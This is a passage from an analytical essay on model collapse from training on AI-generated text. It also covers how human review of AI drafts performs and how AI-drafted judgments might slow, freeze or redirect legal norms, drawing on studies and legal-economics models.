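Giving synthetic examples less weight in training helps, but Dohmatob and colleagues show that with enough data the best weight is close to zero, which amounts to deleting them. Both reducing the weight and deleting the examples require knowing which texts are synthetic, and detectors are a poor way to identify them among edited judgments. In the researchers' test of a 124-million-parameter language model, which used children's stories, moderate amounts of good synthetic text slowed the improvement that more data normally brings. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the test did not show that it would.

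Changing the order of the training data can reduce the error that synthetic text causes. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) includes a test on a language model with 16.1 million parameters, with synthetic shares of 30, 60 and 90 per cent. Mixing synthetic and real text throughout training left a lasting error, as the theory predicted. Training on synthetic text first and real text afterwards reduced it. A court that knew which judgments were AI drafts could train a model on those first and on the human-written judgments last.

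Even when the errors are random, accumulation protects a model only under certain conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) proves that a model fitted by maximum likelihood can stay close to the truth while the real share of its data falls towards zero. The number of new samples per generation needs to grow only very slowly with the number of generations. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) looks for the exact line between collapse and stability for bell curves.

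Barzilai and Shamir's proof assumes that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters, that all versions of the model can produce the same outputs, and that the data carries information about every parameter. Without such conditions, they constructed cases in which the first model is excellent but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though the original data is still in the training set. These cases are artificial, and they think neural networks mostly meet the conditions, at least approximately. But the proof also assumes that each model samples from its full range of outputs, so it doesn't cover a drafting tool that always favours probable tokens.

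Information can also be lost before training starts. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used a dataset of 71 samples with measurements of 4,088 genes. Analysts often narrow such a list to the most relevant genes before they fit a model. When Zhang and Chen replaced the real outcomes with the output of successive models, this step removed genes that would have been kept with the real outcomes. Later fitting cannot recover the removed genes, and accumulation helps only if the relevant genes still rank above the others in the pooled data. A vendor that trains a legal model only on the passages its software ranks as relevant could have the same problem.

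### Experiments with a mixture of old and new text

Most institutions fall somewhere between these cases, because people keep writing new documents. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) calculates how fast fresh real data dilutes old errors. If a is the fresh share in each round, an error shrinks to (1 − a)^(2m) of its original size after m generations. When half of the data is fresh, a quarter of an error remains after one generation and less than 2 per cent after three. When a tenth is fresh, 81 per cent remains after one generation and 12 per cent after ten.

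They checked this over 20 generations on a simple artificial dataset. With 10 per cent fresh data, the model's output became more scattered with each generation. With 50 per cent it spread moderately, and with 90 per cent it stayed stable. Diffusion models mainly generate images, so these shares are not safe limits for text. The formula also assumes that each generation's new errors are small.

*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) used simplified language models to examine a less favourable arrangement, in which developers mix one fixed set of real data with the latest model's output. Enough real data prevents total collapse, but later models are guaranteed to stay close to the first one only if there is exponentially less synthetic data than real data.

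Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report the most specific thresholds for larger language models in *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*. They fine-tuned models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on five tasks, using unfiltered data that was 0 to 50 per cent synthetic. Performance stayed within 3 per cent of the baseline when up to 20 per cent of the data was synthetic, and fell by 8 to 15 per cent when more than 30 per cent was. The largest model tolerated about twice the share of synthetic data that the smallest did.

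I would be wary of treating 20 per cent as a safe limit.

Most of the runs covered a single round of retraining, and none went beyond three. Du and colleagues report that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, worsens two to three generations before accuracy does, but this is hard to establish in so few rounds. They also describe the work of Shumailov and colleagues as a study of image generation, although it included a language model. Du and colleagues' finding on model size seems to conflict with that of Dohmatob and colleagues, whose larger models did worse than smaller ones when trained on very large amounts of purely synthetic text.

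Short experiments can miss model collapse. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues retrained models from the LLaMA and Gemma families, including one with about a billion parameters, in six stages. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier data and the researchers added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100 per cent to 50, 33, 25, 20 and about 15 per cent. With fewer than six stages, they could not reliably observe collapse. When they changed the training method to ignore tokens the model already gave a very high probability, the models tolerated more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data.

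A court that used a model to modernise its old judgments, and then trained on the new versions alone, would be running much the same experiment. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) retrained a small model on radiology reports for four generations, with real reports making up between 0 and 75 per cent of the training data.

### Why leading models have kept improving

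AI text has been spreading across the web for several years, and laboratories deliberately train on synthetic data, yet the leading models have kept getting better. This is partly because training data accumulates. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that Meta trained the first three versions of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. A collection that grows like this can take in a great deal of AI text without losing the older human text.

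Developers also produce synthetic text deliberately, often by having a model rewrite good human documents, and then mix it with human text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), researchers trained models on 21 billion tokens, of which 10 to 90 per cent were synthetic. Every mixture beat a baseline of ordinary web text, which scored 13.8 on a set of tests. The best results, up to 16.8, came with synthetic shares of 60 to 80 per cent. Some of the gain may be due to the human text in the mixtures, which came from a different web collection than the baseline text did.

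The best share varies a lot with the method. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts it at about 12.5 per cent for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25 per cent for one with 6 billion. In *DataOrchestra* (2026), which used models with half a billion parameters, two rewriting methods did poorly on their own, but both beat ordinary web text once the researchers replaced half of the rewritten text with carefully selected human text. Randomly chosen human text helped less reliably, so the quality of the human text also matters.

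These experiments trained new models on synthetic text once, whereas model collapse builds up over repeated rounds of training. They also evaluated models by average scores, which can rise while a model loses a rare rule.

The third reason is that developers can check some kinds of synthetic text against the right answer. Du and colleagues describe STaR, a system that has a model write solutions to mathematical problems and trains only on those that reach the correct result. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even a little such feedback greatly reduced the risk of collapse.

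Law has no such answer key. Software can check that a cited case exists, but not whether a tenant's text message should count as notice. According to *From Collapse to Improvement*, filtering in general still lacks a thorough evaluation. The success of the leading models is therefore weak evidence that a court could safely retrain a small model on its own judgments year after year.

### What a custodian needs to know

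To predict the effect of AI drafts on later models, it is most useful to know whether anyone retrains the drafting tool on the institution's own documents. A court that publishes 10,000 judgments a year, of 3,000 tokens each, adds 30 million tokens. That is two parts in a million of a 15-trillion-token training set, so one court's drafts will hardly affect a general model unless its developer gives them extra weight. If a model is fine-tuned only on that court's judgments, AI drafts could make up all of the fine-tuning data.

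Retraining can also correct an error. Suppose AI drafts 40 per cent of a court's judgments on repairs, the tool always writes "written notice", and judges who draft for themselves never do. If nobody retrains the tool, the phrase appears in 40 per cent of judgments every year. If the court retrains it each year on the previous year's judgments, and the tool then uses the phrase as often as those judgments did, the figure falls to 16 per cent in the second year and about 6 per cent in the third. If AI drafted 90 per cent of judgments, the phrase would still appear in 59 per cent of them in the fifth year.

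That calculation assumes that judges neither copy the word nor strike it out of drafts. The result also depends on the tool's settings. A tool that always chose the most common wording would drop "written" after one retraining in the first court and keep it indefinitely in the second. In both courts it would stop including the text-message rule in drafts, because only 1 per cent of judgments contain it.

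The share of fresh human text therefore matters a lot, and the custodian should estimate it for the documents used for training, since these may differ from the corpus as a whole. Old human judgments help preserve variety, but they can't replace new ones, because judges sometimes change their minds and a model trained mostly on old judgments will keep reproducing the earlier view. The experiments and proofs don't account for this because they treat the original data as the truth.

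The custodian should also ask the vendor what its filter removes. A filter that selects for typical, fluent prose may remove an unusual but correct ruling. A sample of the rejected documents would show which rules are disappearing.

Finally, the forecast needs to include the number of retraining cycles and whether each starts from the original archive or from the previous model's output. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues needed six stages to observe collapse. That would take six years in a court that retrains annually, but six months with a vendor that retrains monthly.

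## Checking whether human review corrects the drafts

The forecasts for retrained models left out the judge or doctor who reads and signs each draft. People often answer worries about the feedback loop by saying that this review makes it harmless. That would be true only if review removed errors, such as the extra "written" before "notice", restored missing content, such as the rule that a text message can count, and preserved variety between authors.

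Variety is the hardest quality for a reviewer to protect. Suppose ten judges writing alone would have justified the notice rule in four different ways, but a drafting tool gives all ten the same sound justification. Even if the judges read their drafts carefully before signing, none of them can tell that three lines of reasoning have disappeared, because each judgment is sound on its own.

### How much of a draft survives

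Doctors tend to keep most of an AI-drafted note. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 volunteer doctors in California who used an AI scribe, software that drafts a note from the audio of a consultation. Across the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied editing figures, the doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words and left 14.9 per cent of the notes untouched. Individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent of words changed, so some barely edited the drafts while others rewrote much of them.

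Clinicians are much more willing to discard drafted replies to patients' messages. At a New York health system, 75 health professionals used only 19.4 per cent of them, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). In a Dutch-language trial, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, 100 clinicians started from the draft for 58 per cent of 919 messages. They kept more than a tenth of the draft's text in 43 per cent of those replies, or about a quarter of all the messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low use in live pilots and near-universal editing. Professionals clearly don't sign whatever the software produces, though a short reply is also easier to write from scratch than a full note.

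### Removing errors

Human review removes errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one invented treatment, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Of the six doctors who worked from that draft, five deleted the invented treatment and the least experienced left it in.

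Reviewers do worse once they trust a tool. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. These figures won't transfer directly to legal drafts, because rating a mammogram is a different task from reviewing a paragraph of law and a good drafting tool should be wrong less often, but they show that expertise gives only partial protection.

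Time pressure matters too. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If an error is present and takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it costs c minutes later on. Checking is then worthwhile only if the probability that the draft contains an error exceeds

κ / (c − R)

With κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is about 0.85 per cent. If the tool's error rate is higher than that and the reviewer knows the rate, the reviewer should check until the chance of a remaining error has fallen to 0.85 per cent. A better tool therefore shortens the checking, but it doesn't reduce errors in the signed texts until its error rate drops below the threshold.

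Reviewers therefore have good reason to concentrate on mistakes that affect the case in front of them, even though an error that distorts a norm may harm someone else years later. In the leaking-roof case, the word "written" causes the judge no trouble, because this tenant did send a letter. If an error would take up only 15 minutes of the reviewer's time, the formula gives 5 / (15 − 10) = 1, so checking saves no time even if every draft contains the error.

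Lijo also tested what happens when a reviewer trusts a tool too much, using an AI model to review short briefs based on company filings. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. The experiment didn't test people, but judges could respond the same way if their court advertises its tool's accuracy to them.

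### Restoring missing content

The evidence is mixed on whether human reviewers miss omissions, which leave nothing on the page to catch the eye. The doctors in Taylor and colleagues' pilot reported omissions in 18 per cent of the 356 drafts they assessed and inventions in 11.5 per cent. Experts in *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) noticed that AI drafts left out doses, group sizes and control results. In an earlier experiment with planted errors, cited by Fox, Markham and colleagues in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), doctors caught omissions about as often as other objective errors.

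These reviewers were looking for missing facts and could compare the draft with a consultation or a set of study results. A judge can similarly check a draft's account of the leak against the case file. But the fact that some courts accept text messages as notice may not be in the file, so the judge would have to know it already or look it up. None of these studies tested that kind of omission.

Not every omission is the tool's fault. The audit of emergency discharge drafts found six omissions, and the researchers checked them against notes that six doctors had written by hand for the same cases. Of those 36 notes, 21 left out the same item as the AI draft. The researchers took this as a sign that the items were unimportant. It also means that counting omissions in AI drafts exaggerates the tool's effect unless the count is compared with one for unaided work.

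Using a second model as the reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because AI reviewers often miss omissions. Fox and colleagues (Fox works for a company that evaluates AI systems) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a sound version and a flawed one. They measured how often AI judges scored the flawed note lower, which guessing would achieve at a rate of 0.5. Eight judge designs achieved rates of 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an addition or alteration, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93; the seven they missed were all omissions.

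Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. Their most sensitive version flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2 per cent, so it could help a human reviewer but not replace one.

### Preserving variety between authors

Slaw's *Resisting the Echo Chamber*, a 2026 column on Canadian judges, argues that the common law grows because judges reason differently, and that a judge who starts from machine text edits it instead of writing their own. Its objection is to judges converging on a model's defaults, not to conformity in itself. It cites a study in which ChatGPT wrote more than 140,000 legal memos and systematically recommended prosecution, even when the researchers asked for a defence perspective, though a prosecutor might find any one of those memos reasonable.

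Most experiments on variety use creative tasks. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People who worked with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative, but their ideas as a group were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse. The diversity figure comes from only six comparisons with 1,017 people. These results explain why review is unlikely to restore variety, since each author has a good reason to keep the AI-assisted version, and each such decision makes the collection more uniform.

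Some of that uniformity is present before any human review. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared ideas from people with ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The AI ideas were more alike in all five, by 0.38 to 5.54 standard deviations, so the size of the effect varies greatly with the task.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied argumentative writing, which is closer to legal work. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, a chatbot to use as they liked. Essays by heavy users were 68.9 per cent more likely to take no side than essays by people without the chatbot. The heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was, so they had little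 reason to go back and restore an opinion.

The 28 people who had the chatbot write less than 40 per cent of their text produced essays much like the control group's. That is encouraging, but participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People with no strong view on money may have been more willing to let it write for them, in which case the chatbot didn't cause all of the difference between heavy and light users' essays.

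A second experiment avoids that problem. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, along with experts' comments and the students' own revisions, and had models from three companies revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students made small changes that took their essays in different directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. Even when asked to correct grammar, a model could alter the argument. One changed a student's claim that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". No person reviewed the models' revisions, so the experiment can't show how many of these changes an author would have reversed. But the results suggest that a court could not restore variety just by giving its judges tools from different vendors.

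Signed professional work shows a similar pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues found about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference that each had one review classed as entirely human and one classed as entirely AI-written. The conference prohibited AI-generated reviews, and senior colleagues could see who wrote each review, but the AI reviews still gave scores a full point higher on average. They also put less weight on clarity and significance and more on reproducibility. An editor reading a single AI review would see a reasonable opinion, because the shift in criteria only shows up across thousands of reviews. Some of that shift may reflect which reviewers chose to use AI.

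Other studies give reasons to expect smaller effects. According to *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), Padmakumar and He found that the similarity of essays written with AI help depended on how diverse the model's suggestions were. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) had one model rewrite a whole set of research abstracts, which weakened traces of the writers' native languages. The paper treats this result as an upper bound because real authors use such tools selectively. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) found that AI polishing made writing styles more alike but preserved the meaning. If that held for judgments, they would become more alike in style, but the law would not change. The altered conclusions that Abdulhai and colleagues found are more serious for a professional norm.

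### Whether a draft changes the reviewer's own view

Review depends on the reviewer having a view that did not come from the draft. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to favour one side. It shifted the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

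*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. People writing with an opinionated assistant spent less effort recalling their own ideas and more on evaluating and developing the ideas on the screen. A judge who opens a finished draft also starts with ideas already on the screen. Neither study tested judges, and a trained judge with a statute to hand should be harder to sway than an online participant writing about social media. Even so, a judge's agreement with a draft is weaker evidence that the draft is right than if the judge had reached the same answer before reading it.

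### When reviewers' choices train the next model

If a tool offers two drafts and the judge keeps one, only the chosen draft enters the corpus. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed the effect of retraining a model on drafts chosen this way. In their theory, a person sees K drafts and picks each one with a probability proportional to e^r, where r measures how appealing it is. After retraining, appealing drafts make up a larger share of the output. A draft's share can grow by at most a factor of K in one round, so offering more choices allows faster change. If the training data contains only chosen drafts, the model eventually produces only the most appealing kind.

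Suppose half of a tool's drafts require a letter to the landlord and half accept a text message. The tool shows each judge two drafts. A judge who sees one of each picks the letter version 60 per cent of the time, which is a mild preference. If p is the current share of letter drafts, the share among the drafts that judges keep is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 0.6

The first term covers judges who see two letter drafts, and the second covers those who see one of each. Starting from 50 per cent, the formula gives 55 per cent after one round. The table shows the results if the court keeps retraining the tool on the chosen drafts, both with and without new human judgments that remain evenly split between the two rules.

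| Rounds of retraining | Letter drafts, no fresh human text | One tenth fresh | Half fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 74% | 68% | 55% |
| 10 | 89% | 75% | 55% |
| 20 | 99% | 79% | 55% |

If no fresh text is added, a 60:40 preference against the text-message rule almost eliminates it from the drafts. Every judge in the example chose freely, and most may have chosen well. The same process would remove the superfluous "written" if judges consistently rejected drafts that contained it.

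The danger is greater when people choose outputs for one quality and the model also learns others that accompany it. Ferbach and colleagues selected generated images by how confidently a classifier could identify them, regardless of subject, and some subjects still displaced others. Judges who choose the more fluent of two drafts could likewise spread whichever legal rule the fluent drafts happen to contain.

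People's preferences can also shift towards what a model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to the theory and tests it on an image generator, using simulated choosers whose preferences drifted towards its output. When Wei and colleagues retrained the generator only on chosen images, an initial preference for aeroplanes raised their share of the output from about 10 per cent to more than 95 per cent within 20 rounds, and an initial preference for cats produced mostly cats. When 90 per cent of the training images in each round were real, the mix stayed close to even from either starting point. When half were real, the four subjects that the researchers were trying to protect each fell from 10 per cent of the output to between 6 and 8 per cent.

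Real data gives less protection against people who choose drafts to skew the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not prevent the damage, and that image quality hardly suffered, so a quality check would have missed the problem. In all of these experiments a formula made the choices, and nobody has yet run such an experiment with judges or doctors.

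### Auditing review

An institution can start testing its own reviewers by using the drafting software's logs to list every word that someone inserted, deleted or replaced before signing. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, did this for 200 notes by 73 clinicians. They grouped 1,804 changes into 713 passages and labelled each with one or more of 11 codes. Tests and procedures featured in 40 per cent of the passages, symptoms in 30.3 per cent and medication in 27.3 per cent, while changes of style were uncommon. Agreement between the eight coders was only moderate (0.57, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), so coders need to practise on the same examples before they start.

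A court could code judges' edits by whether they change facts, legal rules, exceptions, cited cases, degree of certainty, outcome or style. If judges mostly correct names and dates, their edits don't show that anyone has examined the law. The sample should include drafts that judges signed unchanged, which Guo and colleagues left out because they were studying edits.

The next step is to plant omissions. The auditor uses files from closed cases, so that no litigant is at risk, and removes one important item from a draft, such as an exception or a contrary precedent. Reviewers receive these drafts mixed with unaltered ones and others that contain an inserted error, and don't know which is which. The auditor has to check that the item is gone from the whole draft. In Fox and colleagues' notes, 32 per cent of the facts appeared in more than one place, and 44 per cent of attempts to remove every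 trace of a fact failed their checks. An old signed text is also a poor guide to what a draft should contain. All 98 clinician-written notes they examined differed materially from the transcripts of the consultations. The auditor needs to list the required contents from the case file and the law instead.

Planting omissions also avoids arguments about what counts as one, because the auditor already knows what is missing. In *One note in three* (2026), a companion to Fox and colleagues' study of three AI scribes, the checking panel confirmed 24.6 per cent of suspected inventions but only 6.1 per cent of suspected omissions. If the panel had confirmed both at the same rate, omissions would have been the largest class of error.

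The results should give the shares of planted omissions and of planted errors caught, and the false alarms on untouched drafts, for each reviewer and overall. Small audits leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 40 of 60 omissions, the catch rate is 67 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 54 and 77 per cent. Even if they catch all 60, they could still be missing up to 5 per cent, and they would need to catch about 300 in a row to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

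Measuring variety in judges' decisions needs a separate test, because planted omissions only measure how people read one draft. The auditor can give the same closed case file to eight judges, assign four of them at random to work from an AI draft, and count the different reasons and precedents in each group's decisions. Repeating this with several files would show whether judges working from drafts consistently use a narrower range of reasons and precedents. A third group, also assigned at random, could write their own reasoning before consulting the tool. This would show whether limited use preserves variety, which Abdulhai and colleagues could not establish because their light users had chosen how much to use AI.

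## Working out whether a norm will slow, freeze or change direction

Judges who sign flawed drafts may still end up with good law if someone later challenges the flawed rules in court. Theories of how courts discard bad rules predate language models, and they help predict where AI drafts would slow a norm, freeze it or change its direction.

### Which rules people challenge

A court can change a rule only when a case about it comes up, and most disputes settle first. In 1977 Paul Rubin and George Priest separately argued that this filters out inefficient rules, meaning rules that burden one side more than they benefit the other. A rule that tenants must report a leaking roof by letter would be inefficient if it caused tenants a lot of trouble and helped landlords very little.

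Rubin (1998), in *Judge Made Law*, explains that the two sides usually settle because the plaintiff expects to gain less from a trial than the defendant expects to lose. An inefficient rule can prevent settlement when one side expects many similar disputes. A tenants' union that loses more under the letter rule each year than landlords gain has reason to refuse to settle and to challenge the rule itself. In Priest's version, inefficient rules simply raise the stakes of a dispute. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, quotes Priest's conclusion that inefficient rules perish "because they are more likely to be reviewed", and notes that this holds even if judges decide at random.

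Suppose a court reviews a bad rule in one year out of ten and a good rule in one year out of fifty, and tosses a coin each time to decide whether to replace it. A bad rule then lasts 20 years on average and a good one 100 years, so the good rule is in force five sixths of the time.

The theory has not held up well as an account of why law should become efficient, and Rubin himself concluded that it had failed to explain this. William Landes and Richard Posner pointed out that a challenge can strengthen a precedent as well as overturn it. Jack Hirshleifer showed that the law could come to favour whichever side organises most easily, whether or not its preferred rule is efficient. For example, an association of landlords has much more reason to pay for an appeal than a tenant who never expects to rent a leaking flat again. The law professor Todd Zywicki adds that these theories concentrate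 on litigants' demand for rules and leave out the judges who supply them.

### When judges depart from precedent

Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the instability of law*, put the judges back in. They imagine a court deciding when a dog's owner must pay for a bite. The first judge rates dogs from 0 (peaceful) to 1 (aggressive) and makes owners liable above some threshold. A later judge may prefer a different threshold, but replacing the old one takes effort, including "extra writing" and persuading colleagues. If k is the cost of that effort, the later judge overrules the precedent only when

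(existing threshold − preferred threshold)² ≥ 2k

With k = 0.02, the two thresholds must be at least 0.2 apart. If the precedent is 0.5, a judge who prefers 0.65 keeps it and one who prefers 0.75 replaces it. This fits studies of the US Supreme Court, whose justices tend to overrule precedents that conflict with their politics.

A drafting tool could change both sides of this inequality. If it halved k to 0.01, the required distance would fall to about 0.14, and the judge who prefers 0.65 would overrule too. But if reading similar drafts moved that judge's preference to 0.55, the precedent would survive even at the lower k. The tool might not lower k at all, because k is the *extra* effort of departing from a precedent. A tool that writes an orthodox decision in a minute, but takes an afternoon of correction to produce an unorthodox one, makes following precedent easier relative to departing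 from it.

More overruling is not necessarily good. In the model, judges with strongly opposed views keep replacing each other's rules, so the law swings between extremes without settling. Selective litigation doesn't prevent this, because litigants who know which judges sympathise with them will challenge even an efficient rule before a friendly court.

Courts more often change the law by distinguishing, which means keeping a precedent but holding that it doesn't cover cases with some further fact. For example, a court that once ruled that a tenant's phone call wasn't enough and a letter was required might accept a text message that the landlord had opened. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2006) uses the example of dog bites, where the first fact is the dog's aggressiveness and the further fact is the location. A gentle dog off its leash in a playground may be more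 dangerous than a fierce one in an empty forest. If cases are spread evenly over both facts, a threshold of 0.5 on aggressiveness alone gives the wrong answer in a quarter of them. When a moderate judge adds location to the rule, the share of wrong answers falls to an eighth.

A judge may distinguish a precedent without disagreeing with whoever set it, because adding a new fact makes the rule more accurate. Uniform opinions among judges would therefore do less to stop distinguishing than to stop overruling. But judges in the model can only use facts that the parties present. If AI-drafted pleadings leave out the detail that the landlord opened the message, the judge has no basis for distinguishing the precedent.

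Gennaioli and Shleifer call their main result the Cardozo Theorem, after the judge Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote in 1921 that the eccentricities of judges balance one another. They show that if changing the law takes little enough effort, distinguishing improves the law on average, even when many judges are biased. Their proof assumes that equal numbers of judges are biased towards owners and towards victims, so the biases cancel out. If a drafting tool favoured owners in every court, the law could still become more precise, but the biases would no longer cancel out.

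### Why the order of cases matters

The law a court ends up with also depends on which cases it happens to hear first, because later judges start from the rules set in earlier cases. This is called path dependence, and Rubin credits the legal scholar Lewis Kornhauser with showing that any system of precedent has it, except under implausible conditions. Suppose the first dispute about notice involves a tenant who telephoned and a landlord who denies the call. The court may hold that notice must be in writing. If the first case had involved a text message that the landlord admitted reading, the court might have held that notice only needs to reach the landlord.

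Bell argues in *Path Dependence and Legal Development* that the scope for change depends on how many other parts of the law rely on an approach. A court can easily drop a "written notice" rule that appears in one judgment, but if landlords have copied the rule into their leases and housing lawyers into their standard letters, dropping it disrupts all those documents. AI drafts could spread a rule this widely before any appeals court has considered it.

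According to *The Path Dependence of the Law*, precedent restricts judges' ability to adjust to new conditions. It also arguably makes them less likely to see those conditions, because a judge who sees nothing new in a case doesn't have to justify the old rule. A ready-made draft could have the same effect. Judges who wrote out why notice matters had a chance to realise that tenants no longer send letters. They may lose that chance if they only approve a paragraph that already seems sound.

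### Fewer new arguments or more lawsuits

Legal scholars began warning of the risks soon after ChatGPT appeared. Norum (2023) warned that vigorously adopting such tools might "forever sever humanity's connection to the law" by handing its development to algorithms. Cyphert and colleagues feared that lawyers who drafted appeals with AI would offer fewer new arguments. They added that a model trained on too much AI text could leave the law "static and frozen in one moment in time".

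They expect this to push courts towards legal formalism, the view that a case has a correct answer, as a sum does. They contrast it with legal realism, which holds that judges' decisions do and should reflect public policy and current values. A formalist would decide the notice case from the meaning of "notice" and the precedents, while a realist would also ask how tenants and landlords communicate now.

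Fewer new arguments would plausibly slow legal change, but they wouldn't necessarily make the law more formalist. Published judgments contain a lot of policy reasoning, and a model trained on them can reproduce it. The law might then stay frozen around old policy reasons, which is a different problem from applying rules mechanically. Experiments with AI as judge test the formalism claim more directly.

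Cyphert and colleagues also wrote when GPT-4's knowledge largely stopped at September 2021, and retrieval of newer sources has since removed much of that limitation. They left open whether a model can be truly creative and based their argument on lawyers relying on it too much, so the danger depends on what lawyers ask for. A lawyer who requests "a brief on notice" will probably get the usual arguments, but the same tool can suggest ways to attack the rule if asked.

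*The Dead Law Theory* reaches a similar conclusion while criticising originalism, the view that a legal text means what its words meant when it was adopted. It argues that AI text will fill later models' training data, and that marginal legal claims will disappear first. That matches the mathematics of rare wordings when new text replaces old text in the training data. It is less certain when new text is added to the old, because the old texts containing those claims remain.

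Thompson expects AI to speed up legal change in some fields, because it makes going to court cheaper. Let J be the damages at stake, P_T the tenant's estimate of the chance that the tenant wins, P_L the landlord's estimate of the same chance, and C_T and C_L their legal costs. They can settle for an amount S only if

P_T × J − C_T ≤ S ≤ P_L × J + C_L

Suppose a tenant claims £10,000 from a landlord. The tenant thinks the claim has a 70 per cent chance of succeeding, and the landlord thinks it has a 50 per cent chance. If a trial would cost each side £1,500, the tenant will accept anything above £5,500 and the landlord will pay up to £6,500, so they can settle. If AI cuts each side's costs to £800, the tenant will want at least £6,200 and the landlord will pay no more than £5,800, so the case goes to trial and the court gets a chance to reconsider the rule.

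The effect on the law varies by field. In tort law, which covers accidents and other wrongs between people who usually have no contract, Thompson expects more trials and faster change. In contract and property law, AI also makes it cheaper to write thorough agreements, which prevents disputes. A landlord's lawyer could add a clause specifying how tenants must report a leak, so no court would have to decide what "notice" means. Thompson is therefore uncertain about the net effect in those fields, and suggests that litigation may fall in commercial property and rise over mass consumer goods.

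This is a theoretical argument with no data on lawsuits, and some of its assumptions favour the result. It assumes, for instance, that each side's estimate of its chances stays the same. Thompson notes that AI may also help people predict the outcome of a trial, which would reverse the result in the example. If both sides used similar tools and agreed on a 60 per cent chance, they could settle for anything between £5,200 and £6,800 even with the lower costs.

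Cheaper litigation could also weaken the filter that Rubin and Priest described, because people could afford to challenge good rules as well as bad ones. In the coin-toss example, suppose the court reviewed bad rules one year in five and good rules one year in ten. Rules would change much more often, but the good rule would be in force only two thirds of the time instead of five sixths.

The rise in federal lawsuits by people without lawyers shows that filings can increase quickly, but most filings never reach a court with the power to change a rule. A large increase in filings might even slow change if busy judges respond by relying more on drafting tools.

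Both predictions can be true at once. Suppose lawyers bring 100 appeals about notice each year and ask for a new rule in ten of them. If AI doubled the number of appeals but halved the share in which lawyers asked for anything new, the court would still hear ten such requests. Finding out which effect is stronger in a particular field requires counting the appeals in which lawyers ask a court to change or distinguish a rule, since that number can fall while the total rises.

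### A model of one rule replacing another

Unlike these theories, the model below includes a tool that learns from the corpus and adds text to it. The model's numbers are invented for illustration, and nobody has fitted it to a real court.

The old rule requires a letter and the new rule accepts a text message. Let x be the new rule's share of the corpus, counting only documents that deal with the point. Each year a fraction r of the documents in use gives way to new ones. AI drafts a share a of the new documents and people draft the rest. Of the people, a share h favour the new rule. The tool uses the new rule in a share s(x) of its drafts, which depends on how common the rule already is. Then

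next x = (1 − r)x + r[(1 − a)h + a × s(x)]

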